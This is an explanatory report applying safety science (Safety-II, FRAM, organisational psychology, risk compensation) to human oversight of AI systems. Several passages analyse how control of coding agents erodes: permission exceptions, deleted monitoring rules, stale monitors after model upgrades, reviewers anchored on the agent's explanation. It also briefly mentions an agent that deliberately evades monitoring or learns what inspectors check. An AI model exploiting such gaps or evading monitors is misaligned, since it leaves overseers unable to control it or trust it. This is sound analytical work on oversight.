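| Bad weather was a threat in almost 60% | Observed flights (FAA) | How bad the weather was |
| A malfunction was a threat in 20% | Observed flights (FAA) | How serious it was, and what would have happened if the crew had done nothing |
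| 97% landed safely | Unstabilised approaches (FAA) | Whether the crew should have landed |
| 12.4% kept to the published route and heights | More than 10 million arrivals at 32 US airports (Holbrook and colleagues) | Why the others departed from them |

These figures are strong evidence that pilots adjust constantly. They count against one claim in Hollnagel and colleagues' paper, that aviation is among the well-engineered industries where people need to make few adjustments. But the figures do not show how many accidents the adjustments prevent.

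NASA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article in a pilots' union magazine, tries to put a number on that. It calculates that pilots intervened to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed. From 2007 to 2016, jets worldwide completed about 629,000 flights per accident. If pilots managed a malfunction on 20% of those flights, and human error contributed to 80% of accidents (the upper figure that Holbrook and colleagues give), the sum is:

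629,000 × 0.20 / 0.80 ≈ 157,000

The calculation treats every flight with a malfunction as one the pilots saved. If only 1 malfunction in 1,000 would have led to an accident without the crew's help, pilots prevented about 157 accidents for each one involving human error. If the figure is 1 in 100,000, they prevented fewer than two. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, because observers only see flights on which the crew did respond. The comparison also leaves out the errors that pilots made on normal flights without causing an accident, although the same observers record those.

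Individual emergencies give clearer evidence, since it is easier to work out what would have happened otherwise. In 2008 a British Airways Boeing 777 lost power in both engines just before landing at Heathrow. The situation was unprecedented, and the crew kept the wings level until the aircraft hit the ground. A year later, birds disabled both engines of a US Airways Airbus over New York. The captain landed on the Hudson River, and the NTSB concluded that this gave those on board the best chance of surviving. No procedure would have done as well, though the outcome was also partly due to the Airbus's flight-control software.

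The figures on unstabilised approaches are harder to interpret. An approach is unstabilised if the aircraft is, for example, too fast or too high for that point in its descent. Airlines generally tell crews to abandon such an approach and go around for another try. In the FAA group's data, crews went around on only 3% of unstabilised approaches. They landed within all the limits on 87%, and on the other 10% they landed safely but exceeded some limit, such as by touching down slightly too far along the runway. Crews also exceeded a limit in 98% of the go-arounds, such as the maximum speed for the flaps.

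An advocate of Safety-II could say that the pilots' judgment suited the situation better than the rule did. A critic could say that crews learn from each safe landing to ignore a rule meant for the rare approach that ends in disaster. The data fit both views because a sample of 9,155 flights is too small to show whether following or ignoring the rule leads to more accidents. At one accident per 629,000 flights, the expected number in the sample is about 0.015.

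To learn why pilots depart from plans, Holbrook and colleagues interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights and asked each to describe an unexpected event in routine work. The pilots talked about buying time, listening to other crews on the shared radio frequency, and deciding in advance what would make them switch to another plan. Pilots who had hit a bird announced it on the radio so that the aircraft behind them could take care, though the extra work did not help their own flight. The researchers did not ask how often such things happen, so the interviews help explain why pilots depart from plans but not how often they do.

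Pilots rarely report these actions because they see adapting as part of the job. An airline that wanted to record them would also need to avoid judging them by their results. Holbrook and colleagues note that rejecting a take-off is only sometimes the safer choice, and a bad decision can still end well.

### When workers know more than the tool

People who work with AI make similar adjustments. At the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, using a risk score that a statistical tool calculates from administrative records. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared these with the correct scores and reported in 2020 that screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong,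 even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

In 2022, Anna Kawakami and colleagues explained how the screeners might do this. They watched and interviewed hotline workers, who used context that the tool lacked. For instance, a screener who has listened to the caller may suspect that the report is part of a custody dispute, which the records behind the score would not show. The workers also considered what they believed the tool was good at and how their managers expected them to use it.

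This finding is the opposite of what the medical experiments on automation bias found, which may be largely because the screeners had information that the tool lacked. A physician reading a written case sees little that the AI system has not seen. The screener has independent evidence from the call, which in THERP's terms lowers the dependence between the two checks. Still, the 2020 study covers one county, and "less likely to follow" does not mean that screeners caught most of the wrong scores. The tool is also older than current language models, which could read a transcript of the call as well as the records. Such a model might give better advice, but the screener would then have less to add as a second check.

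People make other adjustments just to get a tool to work. Sarah Fox and colleagues introduced the term "patchwork" in 2023 for the human labour that fills the gap between what an AI tool is supposed to do and what it accomplishes. They studied cleaning and recycling work, where employees have to help machines that their employers bought to save labour. Similarly, the FAA group found that pilots regularly fall back on simpler autopilot settings and their own calculations because the flight computer cannot easily handle some instructions from air traffic control.

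Patchwork matters to a risk assessment because it can make a tool look more reliable than it is. Suppose an AI system handles 800 of 1,000 tasks correctly, and workers quietly repair 190 of the other 200. Managers see 10 failures and a 99% success rate. Suppose they credit the system with this rate and halve the staff, and the remaining workers can repair only 95 tasks. Failures would rise from 10 to 105, even though the AI system had not changed.

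*Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) reviews studies of people working with AI and concludes that causal evidence about resilience is only beginning to appear. Most studies measure output or reliance instead. One study of 5,172 customer-support agents found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15%. We can infer little from this about what the agents would do if the assistant began giving wrong answers. The paper suggests that employers also record near misses, overrides and recovery times, and sometimes have less experienced staff work without the AI system to see whether they are learning or losing skills.

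Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent interrupt it more often, which may be a sign that they are adapting to its shortcomings. But counting interruptions is not enough to tell how many were needed. A study like the one in Allegheny County would compare how often users interrupt the agent when it is wrong with how often they do so when it is right.

### How reasonable adjustments combine

Analysts can use Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to study adjustments before an accident. They divide the work into functions, or activities such as "compare the prediction with the gas detectors", and describe each by up to six aspects.

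| Aspect | Meaning | Example at the hydrogen terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it works on | A new prediction |
| Output | What it produces | A decision to continue or pause |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The detectors are switched on |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up | The operator's attention |
| Control | What regulates how people do it | The manual |
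| Time | When it must happen or finish | Within the 200 seconds that the prediction covers |

Two functions are coupled when the output of one serves as an aspect of the other, such as a precondition. For instance, the technicians' output, a working detector, is a precondition for the operator's comparison. The analyst then asks how each output normally varies, for example in timing or precision, and what happens if several vary at once. One night the technicians might be a few hours behind, leaving a detector off, when a ship arrives early and the operator is busy with its paperwork. Each of these events is ordinary, but their combined effect, the "resonance" in the method's name, can let a leak go unnoticed.

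Carlucci and colleagues used FRAM for part of their study of AI developers and described six functions. The four working functions are a developer using a coding agent, the agent writing and running code, reviewers and automated checks deciding whether to accept the code, and a monitoring team examining the agent's activity. The other two supply the computing infrastructure and set the policies. Because the policies govern all four working functions, changing them can weaken several safeguards at once.

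In the pattern called correlated control drift, people make a series of decisions over weeks or months that reduce their control of an agent. They grant exceptions to the agent's permissions so that work can continue. They delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything. They keep the same review requirements as the number of code changes grows, and they do not update the agent's standing instructions after a model upgrade. Each decision is easy to defend, but they all weaken control because the same pressures lie behind them.

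When several teams each relax a check because they rely on the others, the risk rises more than any one team expects. Suppose a dangerous change has to get past three independent checks, each of which misses 10% of such changes. Together they miss 1 in 1,000. If one team relaxes its check until it misses 20% and the other checks stay the same, the total rises to 2 in 1,000. If all three teams do this, each expecting the others to stay the same, the total rises to 8 in 1,000 (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

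Carlucci and colleagues found three other patterns, which do not depend on people gradually relaxing the rules:

- A model upgrade changes the agent's behaviour overnight, while the monitoring is still set up for the previous model.
- The agent's code and tests gradually fill the codebase, so its own habits become the standard for judging its later work.
- A reviewer reads the agent's explanation before or alongside the code, and then checks whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging it independently.

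A careful reviewer with plenty of time could still fall into the last of these. The monitoring team may not help, because it examines sessions after they end, so its warning can arrive after the reviewer has accepted the code.

FRAM is meant for work that analysts have observed. Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents. They acknowledge that they therefore modelled work as imagined, and that they have not confirmed that any of the patterns occur in practice. To check for drift, a developer could count its permission exceptions and record their ages, compare the volume of AI-written code with reviewers' capacity, and check the quality of a sample of reviews. The software company that He and colleagues studied already has one part of this evidence, and its records show pressure on reviewers but do not establish any harm.

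The method is also hard to apply to AI agents. It normally assumes that technology varies little, an assumption Carlucci and colleagues had to drop. It also assumes that variation comes from people and systems doing their best in imperfect conditions, so an agent that deliberately evaded monitoring would need a different kind of analysis.

### Does studying success make work safer?

Nancy Leveson co-edited one of the first books on resilience engineering with Hollnagel and David Woods, but she has become a severe critic of Safety-II. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) argues that Safety-I is little or nothing like what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. In her later paper, she says that purely reactive safety work has never existed. Hospitals sterilise their instruments without waiting for an infection, and engineers look for hazards while a design is still on paper.

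She is right about engineers, as fault trees and STPA show. Her criticism is less fair to Hollnagel and colleagues, whose description of Safety-I includes assessing risks in advance. They also have a point that organisations collect far more data on failures than on successes. The FAA group and Holbrook and colleagues both say this of aviation, which keeps better records than most industries. But airlines were already sending observers on normal flights by 2005, so the idea of studying ordinary work is older than the term Safety-II.

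Leveson's more damaging objection is that the phrase "things go right" doesn't specify which successes count. A chemical plant can meet its production quota more often while also releasing more toxic waste, so more things go right and more things go wrong. At the hydrogen terminal, finishing the transfer on time would be a poor measure of safety. Keeping the gas below its flammability limit throughout would be a better one, but that is a safety constraint of the kind STPA already uses.

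She also warns that success makes people overconfident, which fits Rasmussen's account of drift. Her warning is a good reason not to rely on success alone for lessons, though Hollnagel and colleagues do not propose relying on it alone.

There is little evidence on whether organisations that adopt Safety-II go on to have fewer accidents. In *The Emperor has no clothes*, a critical review, Cooper (2020) groups Safety-II with several related movements, such as "Safety Differently", under the name "New View". An evaluation would first have to establish which version an organisation had adopted. In *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach*, Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues (2026) list five competing definitions of resilience in engineering and find no agreed way to measure how well a system returns to normal.

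Accidents are also too rare to show quickly whether a safety measure works. Holbrook and colleagues cite an estimate that, at a rate of one fatal accident per 10 million flights, a measure's effect could take up to six years to appear in the statistics. By then the airlines would have changed thousands of other things. Liu and colleagues summarise measured results for programmes that teach individual workers to be more resilient, with an average benefit of 0.26 standard deviations soon after the training and 0.07 later on. But these programmes help individuals cope with pressure, which is different from making a terminal able to cope with a failed detector.

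A simulator experiment could test the idea faster. Researchers could tell half the crews to follow a procedure strictly and let the rest depart from it, then give both groups some emergencies that the procedure fits and some that it does not. If freedom helps when the procedure does not fit but hurts when it does, the airline would need to know how often each kind of emergency occurs.

Workarounds can cause accidents. Pilots sometimes fall back on simpler autopilot settings such as vertical speed mode, in which the aircraft climbs or descends at a rate the pilot chooses. In October 2004, the crew of a Pinnacle Airlines jet used this mode to climb to 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the rate of climb while the aircraft lost speed, and the jet later crashed in Missouri, killing both pilots. The NTSB called this a misuse of automation. The mode helps crews meet awkward instructions on an ordinary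 descent, but it was dangerous at high altitude, where the engines had little power to spare.

The blog post *safe by design* (2020) describes the underlying disagreement. Leveson holds that if safety depends on people adapting, the designers have not done their job. Resilience engineers reply that every design is incomplete, so people will always have to adapt. Both can be right about the same workplace. If the terminal's operator phones the ship every night because its tank pressure is missing from the screen, the company should add the reading. The operator will still need the phone when something happens that nobody thought to display. Until the company makes the change, an assessor who credits the nightly call as a barrier should check whether the other operators make it too.

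## What does organisational psychology say makes people act safely?

Not all the operators at the hydrogen terminal will phone the ship when its tank pressure is missing from the screen. Some may not know the reading matters, some may be too busy, and some may remember the last person who delayed a transfer getting into trouble. Organisational psychology, the study of how people behave at work, tries to explain such differences by looking at the job, the team and the organisation as well as the person.

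### Ability, motivation and opportunity

In 1982, the management researchers Melvin Blumberg and Charles Pringle described performance as a product of three things, which psychologists now usually call ability, motivation and opportunity:

Performance = f(ability × motivation × opportunity)

Because the three are multiplied, someone who completely lacks one cannot make up for it with the others. Suppose an operator scores 0.9 for both ability and motivation to compare the prediction with the gas detectors, but only 0.2 for opportunity, because the ship's paperwork takes up the time. The product is 0.16. A training course that raises ability to 1 increases the product to 0.18. Giving the paperwork to someone else, so that opportunity rises to 0.8, increases it to 0.65. Nobody can measure the three this precisely, but the formula helps explain why another course often does little for an overworked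 operator.

Like organisational psychologists, human reliability analysts consider training and time pressure, but they start from a defined task and ask how often people fail at it. Organisational psychologists also study what people do for safety when no task requires it. They distinguish safety compliance, which means following procedures, from safety participation, which includes helping colleagues and suggesting improvements. An event tree, which can represent an operator skipping a check, has no obvious place for an operator who persuades the company to redesign a screen.

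*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist, Wallace and colleagues, 2009) combined earlier studies to compare influences on safety. Workers' safety knowledge and motivation were most strongly related to how safely they behaved. Safety climate, meaning employees' perceptions of their organisation's safety policies and practices, was almost as strongly related. Accidents and injuries, however, were most strongly related to the safety climate that a whole group shared, possibly because an accident often depends on what several people do.

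Much of this research relies on questionnaires, and workers who like their employer may rate both the safety climate and their own behaviour highly. The direction of causation is also uncertain. Beus, in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, points out that many studies measured the climate after the injuries had happened. Someone who broke a wrist last month may rate the company's safety policies lower because of the injury.

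Injury records may also miss many injuries. Beus cites a 2009 US government audit suggesting that employees fail to report up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear discipline or losing a bonus. If workers with the harshest managers hide the most injuries, the worst climates will seem safer than they are, and researchers will underestimate how much climate matters.

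### Learning by making mistakes

Employers often respond to a safety problem with training, but *How Does Training Contribute to Workplace Safety?* (Bisbey, Linhardt and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers had yet to examine critically how much it helps. One method, error management training, encourages learners to make mistakes. Trainees get some basic information, for instance about new software, and then attempt difficult tasks with little guidance. The trainer tells them to expect errors and to think about what they can learn from each one.

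*Effectiveness of Error Management Training* (Keith and Frese, 2008) combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants. The studies compared error management training with either step-by-step instruction or free exploration without encouragement to make errors. The results use Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations. The last column converts d into a percentage, assuming that scores follow a normal curve.

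| Performance measured | d | Share of the comparison group that the average trainee outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.44 | 67% |
| Tests after training | 0.56 | 71% |
| Tasks similar to those in training | 0.20 | 58% |
| Tasks that needed new solutions | 0.80 | 79% |

The method had no clear advantage during training, so a manager who judged trainees by their course scores might drop it too early. It helped most with unfamiliar problems, which procedures are least likely to cover.

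Some studies found the opposite. In one on searching electronic databases, people given step-by-step instruction did better by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Beginners may not be able to tell good search results from bad ones, so their errors teach them little. Across the 24 studies, the method worked when the task gave clear feedback and had no reliable effect when it did not, though the difference between the two sets of studies could be due to chance. Reviewers of AI outputs face the same difficulty, because a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. If they practise on old outputs, someone has to show them afterwards which ones were wrong.

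Nearly all the studies taught computer skills in a laboratory, mostly to students, and measured task performance rather than accidents. Practising mistakes with real hydrogen would also be too dangerous. But Keith and Frese describe a related study in which firefighters read about incidents that a commander had handled badly. They then identified more problems in new scenarios than firefighters who had read success stories.

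Trainees also need to believe that their mistakes will not count against them. At a workshop in June 2024, the psychologist Tara Behrend described students who were using an AI-based system for surgical training. They feared making mistakes that the system would record, so they performed unnaturally and the training worked less well. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) reports her account, which includes no figures. If it is accurate, a human error probability estimated from those recordings would reflect how students operate when they are afraid.

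### When the easy work disappears

A job can make good work difficult even for a capable and willing person. In 1979, the US researcher Robert Karasek argued that the strain of a job depends on the combination of its demands and the control it gives the worker. All four kinds of job in his model could exist around an AI system.

| | Little control | Much control |
|---|---|---|
| High demands | High strain: a reviewer has to clear 60 outputs an hour in a fixed order | Active: an investigator has urgent cases but decides how to handle them |
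| Low demands | Passive: an operator watches a quiet screen and rarely makes a decision | Low strain: an engineer examines old logs at their own pace |

Karasek expected high-strain jobs to harm workers' health and active jobs to help them learn. Later research has supported the separate effects of demands and control more consistently than the idea that control protects people from high demands. A company that gives reviewers more control should therefore not assume they can also take on more work.

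Automation can change a job's demands without anyone planning it. At the same workshop, Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, described a call centre that automated its easy calls to become more efficient. Those calls had given staff a break. Without them, workers handled one difficult call after another and became more stressed and anxious. This too is a speaker's account, but it is plausible because removing easy calls raises the share of difficult ones.

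Suppose a worker spends six hours a day on the phone, taking 40 easy calls of 3 minutes each and 20 difficult calls of 12 minutes each. If an AI system takes over the easy calls and the worker still spends six hours on the phone, they will handle 30 difficult calls. A manager who measures workload by counting calls will see it fall from 60 to 30, although the number of difficult calls has risen by half.

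A company that uses AI to clear simple cases and sends only the hard ones to people could create the same problem. If two-thirds of the cases were easy when the company measured its error rate, that rate would no longer apply. Banks recommended involving workers early in the design of AI systems. Here, the workers could have told the company which cases gave them a rest.

### Designing the overseer's job

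Watching an AI system can also be a bad job. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked people to try the job and then design something better. They held four workshops, each with three participants who had marked students' work in computer science or psychology. Each group met twice, for two hours each time.

In the first session, participants had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had marked 82 answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the system's, which they later considered inefficient. They reported feeling frustrated, bored or useless, and some were unsure what they were responsible for. One participant had a better experience after deciding to look for students whom the system might have failed unfairly.

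In the second session, the participants designed paper versions of a better screen. Faas and colleagues then combined the participants' ideas with the SMART model, an existing theory of good work, to produce 12 design considerations in five groups.

| Good work is… | What designers should consider | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Varied skills and a meaningful contribution | A separate area for borderline cases |
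| Possible to master | Understanding the AI and one's own role, and getting feedback | The AI's average certainty for each exercise |
| Autonomous | Choice of timing and method | Saving an answer to review later |
| Relational | Contact with colleagues, the people affected and the AI | Sharing unusual answers with other overseers |
| Tolerable | A manageable load and no conflict between roles | Progress measures, and asking the AI to re-mark an answer |

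Two of the four groups also left out an "accept" button for individual answers, so that overseers would not slip back into marking every answer themselves. Leaving it out is a clever way to show overseers what their job is without written instructions.

But a more satisfying job does not always make people more effective. One participant wanted to start with the answers the AI system was least certain about, which is sensible when time is limited but would miss confident mistakes, like the wrong prediction at the hydrogen terminal. Some participants wanted the AI to have a human-like character they could talk to, and Faas and colleagues warn that this could bias the overseer.

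The study has no evidence that the new designs help people catch more errors. Its 12 participants were aged 20 to 32, had little or no experience using AI for marking, and did the task for only 20 minutes. The next step would be to give overseers different versions of the screen for several weeks, plant errors, and count how many they catch and how many false alarms they raise. Sterz and colleagues made an overseer's motivation one of their conditions for effective oversight, and the study suggests that the job itself can wear down that motivation, even in people chosen for their good intentions.

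### Why a safer team can report more errors

In the early 1990s, the Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson expected hospital units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer medication errors. Her 1996 paper, summarised in Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, covered eight units at two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators searched patients' charts, visited the units daily and collected confidential reports. Staff rated their managers and teams in a separate survey.

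The investigators detected between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, depending on the unit, and units with better leaders tended to have more detected errors. The correlation between a unit's error rate and its rating for the nurse manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. The relationship remained when Edmondson allowed for how ill the patients were.

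She concluded that staff in the well-led units were more willing to report errors. Coaching correlated at 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports, but at only 0.31 with errors that also appeared in the charts, and the weaker correlation could be due to chance. Another researcher, who had not seen the error rates or the survey, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. With one clear exception, his ranking closely matched the error rates. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial".

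Eight units is a small sample, and the survey's measure of willingness to report did not correlate statistically significantly with the error rates. Edmondson also acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected. The open units may have made fewer errors, more errors or about the same number.

Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) quotes her as saying that the differences belonged to small work groups, typically of 4 to 20 people, not to a whole hospital's culture. An AI company's average score on a staff survey could therefore hide a team where nobody admits mistakes.

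*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) developed the idea of psychological safety in a study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that members can admit errors and raise concerns without being punished. Close-knit teams do not necessarily have it, since their members may be less willing to disagree. Teams with more psychological safety were more likely to ask for help, seek feedback and discuss errors, and teams that did these things performed better. A team's confidence in its own ability was not related to these behaviours once Edmondson controlled for psychological safety. The study did not measure accidents, and good performance may also increase psychological safety.

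Edmondson's hospital result affects how anyone should read an error count, because the count has two parts:

Reported errors = actual errors × share reported

Suppose the people reviewing an AI system's outputs make 100 serious mistakes in a year and report 20% of them. A new manager improves the work and stops punishing people who admit mistakes. The next year they make 60 mistakes and report 70%. Reports rise from 20 to 42 while mistakes fall by 40%, so an executive who saw only the reports would think the new manager had made things worse. Conversely, Banks warned at the workshop that rewarding people for having no accidents can encourage them not to report accidents.

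Researchers also interpret reported errors differently. In *The Safety Organizing Scale*, Vogus and Sutcliffe developed a questionnaire about how hospital nurses keep patients safe, and treated fewer reported errors as evidence of greater safety. In Edmondson's study, fewer reported errors could mean that staff were afraid to report them. Researchers need an independent check to tell which explanation is right.

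An organisation can estimate what share of its mistakes staff report by auditing a sample of its work. If auditors find 20 mistakes and staff had already reported 14 of them, the reporting rate is about 70%, so 42 reports in total suggest about 60 mistakes. The true number will be higher if auditors and staff tend to overlook the same mistakes. Comparing AI developers by the number of incidents they disclose requires a similar check, because the developer that discloses the most incidents may be the most honest.

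### Learning from success and from disaster

In the 1980s, researchers began studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants to find out how some organisations do dangerous work for years with very few serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), people in these organisations tend to treat small irregularities as signs of possible trouble, check one another's work and take maintenance seriously. They also tend to share responsibility for safety while being clear about who makes each decision.

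The main reason to doubt this research is that it began with successful cases. Suppose a well-run plant has a 1% chance of a major accident each year and a badly run plant has a 5% chance. The well-run plant has an 82% chance of going 20 years without a major accident (0.99²⁰), and the badly run plant has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰). Researchers who study only plants with clean records will therefore include some badly run ones that were lucky. They also need to study plants that had accidents, because people there may have checked one another's work just as often.

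The sociologist Diane Vaughan instead studied a failure, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The shuttle broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed in cold weather. Seals had been damaged on earlier flights, but because those flights returned safely, engineers and managers came to accept the damage as normal. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. It resembles the drift towards danger that Rasmussen described, but Vaughan paid more attention to how people came to see a warning sign as routine. NASA's staff largely followed its procedures when they accepted the damage, so counting violations would have given little warning.

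A team could come to accept an AI agent exceeding its permissions in the same way. Engineers investigate the first case, but by the fiftieth harmless one they may list it as a known fault, even though the agent now has access to more important systems.

Kroll and colleagues use *Challenger* and other disasters to draw six lessons that they believe AI developers have not learned.

| Lesson | Example from the past | Possible form in AI |
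|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | *Challenger* | Treating a good test score as proof of safety |
| Incentives can favour growth over safety | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers who cannot veto a release |
| Constant rush uses up safety margins | Chernobyl | Releasing models quickly to keep up with competitors |
| People suppress bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Sidelining research on harm |
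| Safe parts can form an unsafe system | Chernobyl | Relying on filters around a model |
| Organisations push responsibility onto operators | Uber's crash in Tempe | Making the human reviewer answer for the AI |

The bank's risk department ran a test showing that rising interest rates could endanger the bank's investments. The department responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed.

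This approach has the opposite weakness to research on high-reliability organisations. Kroll and colleagues chose disasters to study, but many companies with rushed staff and impatient managers never have one. The lessons suggest good questions to ask an AI developer, but they do not show how much each problem raises the risk.

Kroll and colleagues also reject the idea of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, and argue that AI is less novel than many people believe. The old disasters support that claim less strongly, because an AI system, unlike a rubber seal, could learn what its inspectors look for.

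### Do people speak up inside AI companies?

Several *Challenger* engineers warned against launching in the cold, but managers at NASA and its contractor went ahead. Psychological safety helps people raise a concern but does not ensure that anyone acts on it. Kroll and colleagues argue that critics also need protection, access to information and real influence over decisions. Appointing an official critic may achieve little, since experiments have found that a devil's advocate has limited effect when everyone knows the objections are part of an exercise.

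Evidence about AI companies comes mostly from individual accounts. Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, testified in 2021 that the company had ignored its own researchers' findings about Instagram's effects on teenage girls. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns publicly. At the National Academies workshop, Melissa Valentine of Stanford University described data scientists who had less authority than others on their team and had to compromise on methods they considered important.

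These accounts show that obstacles exist but not how common they are. Contented employees have little reason to write an open letter, and frightened ones may not dare to. A company could learn more from an anonymous survey asking employees on every team whether they had seen a safety problem in the past six months, whether they raised it and what happened next. If 40 of the 50 people who saw a problem raised it, but only four of those concerns changed anything, improving how the company responds would be more urgent than encouraging people to speak up.

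Some people don't report problems because they are busy. Anita Tucker observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals, who each met almost one problem an hour, such as a missing medicine. The nurses found a quick fix for 93% of the problems and reported only 7% to someone who might deal with the cause. They were experienced and dedicated, and their hospitals had a reputation for good nursing, but in Blumberg and Pringle's terms they had little opportunity to do more. Software engineers who spend all day patching an AI tool's mistakes may likewise never find time to report them.

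Kroll and colleagues warn managers not to treat culture as something they can install like a computer's operating system. They give more weight to commitments that leaders make in advance, and take their example from large technology companies. In site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping online services running, a team agrees on how much failure it will tolerate. A target of 99.9% availability, for instance, allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Once a service uses up its allowance, the team delays new features. Leaders can often overrule the delay, but they must then explain the decision in a written review.

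An AI developer could set a similar limit on how often its agents may exceed their permissions before it pauses a release. Engineers would not have to argue for each pause, and a fault could not become accepted just because it had not yet caused harm. However, leaders would have less reason to keep to this limit than to one on outages, because a company loses money when its own service goes down, while other people may bear most of the harm from an unsafe agent. Kroll and colleagues expect that in such cases pressure will have to come from outside the company, for example through regulation.

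## What is missed when people are treated as variables to control?

If an AI developer limits how often its agents may exceed their permissions, engineers might respond by making the agents more careful, giving them wider permissions that are harder to exceed, or arguing that a borderline case doesn't count. Each response reduces the number of violations, but only the first makes the agents safer.

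A model that treats behaviour as a fixed input leaves out responses like these. It may also leave out the harm of losing the power to make one's own decisions. That loss can be bad for a person even if nobody is injured and nothing is damaged, and the usual risk equations have no term for it.

### When a better AI system gets a worse reviewer

Suppose an AI system makes a mistake in 4% of cases and the person reviewing its output misses 10% of those mistakes, so 0.4% of cases end with an uncorrected mistake. The developer then halves the system's error rate to 2%. If the reviewer still missed 10% of mistakes, the rate of uncorrected mistakes would fall to 0.2%. But the reviewer notices that the system is nearly always right, relaxes, and starts to miss 20%, so the rate stays at 0.4%.

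| Reviewer's miss rate after the upgrade | Cases with an uncorrected mistake | Expected improvement lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | None |
| 15% | 0.3% | Half |
| 20% | 0.4% | All |
| 25% | 0.5% | More than all |

The company might not notice that the reviewer has become less careful. In 10,000 cases, the reviewer used to catch 360 mistakes and now catches 160. With the same care as before, the reviewer would have caught 180, but a manager who expects a better system to make fewer mistakes has little reason to worry about the other 20.

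The reviewer may be acting sensibly. Let e be the AI system's error rate, L the time a missed mistake later costs the reviewer, and c the time a careful check takes. If a careful check always finds the mistake, it saves the reviewer time only when:

e × L > c

Suppose a check takes 1 minute and a missed mistake causes the reviewer 40 minutes of extra work. At a 4% error rate, each check saves the reviewer an average of 1.6 minutes, so it is worth doing. At 2%, it saves only 0.8 minutes, which is less time than the check takes. The patient or customer who suffers from the mistake may lose far more than 40 minutes, but that loss isn't part of the reviewer's calculation unless the company includes it.

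Airports partly remedy this by having X-ray machines sometimes insert a picture of a weapon into the image of an ordinary bag, so that screeners see threats more often than passengers bring them. Planting errors among an AI system's outputs could similarly let reviewers see errors more often than the system makes them.

### How much do people compensate?

Economists and psychologists call this kind of adjustment risk compensation. In 1975, the US economist Sam Peltzman argued that the car safety rules of the 1960s had failed to reduce road deaths. In his analysis, the rules protected people inside cars, but drivers took more risks, and extra pedestrian deaths cancelled out the benefit. In 1982, the Canadian psychologist Gerald Wilde went further with his theory of risk homeostasis. He proposed that people adjust their behaviour to keep risk at a level they are willing to accept, much as a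 thermostat keeps a room at its set temperature.

Wilde's favourite evidence came from a taxi company in Munich that fitted some of its cars with anti-lock brakes. Over three years, those cars had about as many accidents as the others. Observers who rode as passengers, without knowing which brakes a car had, found that drivers with anti-lock brakes drove less carefully.

Most other evidence points to partial compensation or none. In a 2003 study, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared US states before and after seat belts became compulsory. The laws reduced deaths among people in cars, and they found no significant rise in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. US road deaths per mile have also fallen by more than three-quarters since the mid-1960s. Better roads and medical care account for some of that fall, but it would be hard to explain if drivers always restored the old level of risk.

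In a 2000 review, the road safety researcher James Hedlund suggested that people are more likely to compensate for a safety measure by changing their behaviour if they notice it, it affects them, they have a reason to change, and they are free to do so. Drivers hardly notice a collapsible steering column, so they are less likely to compensate for it. A reviewer with a quota sees the AI system's mistakes become rarer, has a strong reason to speed up, and usually decides alone how carefully to read. All four conditions hold, so the reviewer may compensate more than a driver with a seat belt does.

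Evidence is mixed on whether doctors look less carefully when they use AI to find growths in the bowel. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less when the AI was on, perhaps because they waited for it to mark something. But in the paper's own trial, doctors spent longer inspecting the bowel with the AI than without it. The recorded times leave out procedures in which the doctor removed tissue, so this is only weak evidence of extra care.

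For the invented reviewer, an analyst with no other information could reasonably report a range of 0.2% to 0.4%, then measure the miss rate again after the upgrade. Assuming full compensation would be as careless as assuming none, because it implies that improving an AI system is pointless.

### Attackers who study the defences

A tired reviewer doesn't mean to defeat a safeguard, but an attacker does. Misuse models commonly represent attackers by their skill, their number of attempts and their chance of success. A similar formula became common in the United States for assessing terrorism:

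Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

One formula for risk multiplies threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that it succeeds) and consequence (the resulting loss). In 2008, the US risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that this formula fails when attackers take defences into account when choosing targets. The threat to a target then depends on its vulnerability, so an analyst cannot estimate the two separately and multiply them.

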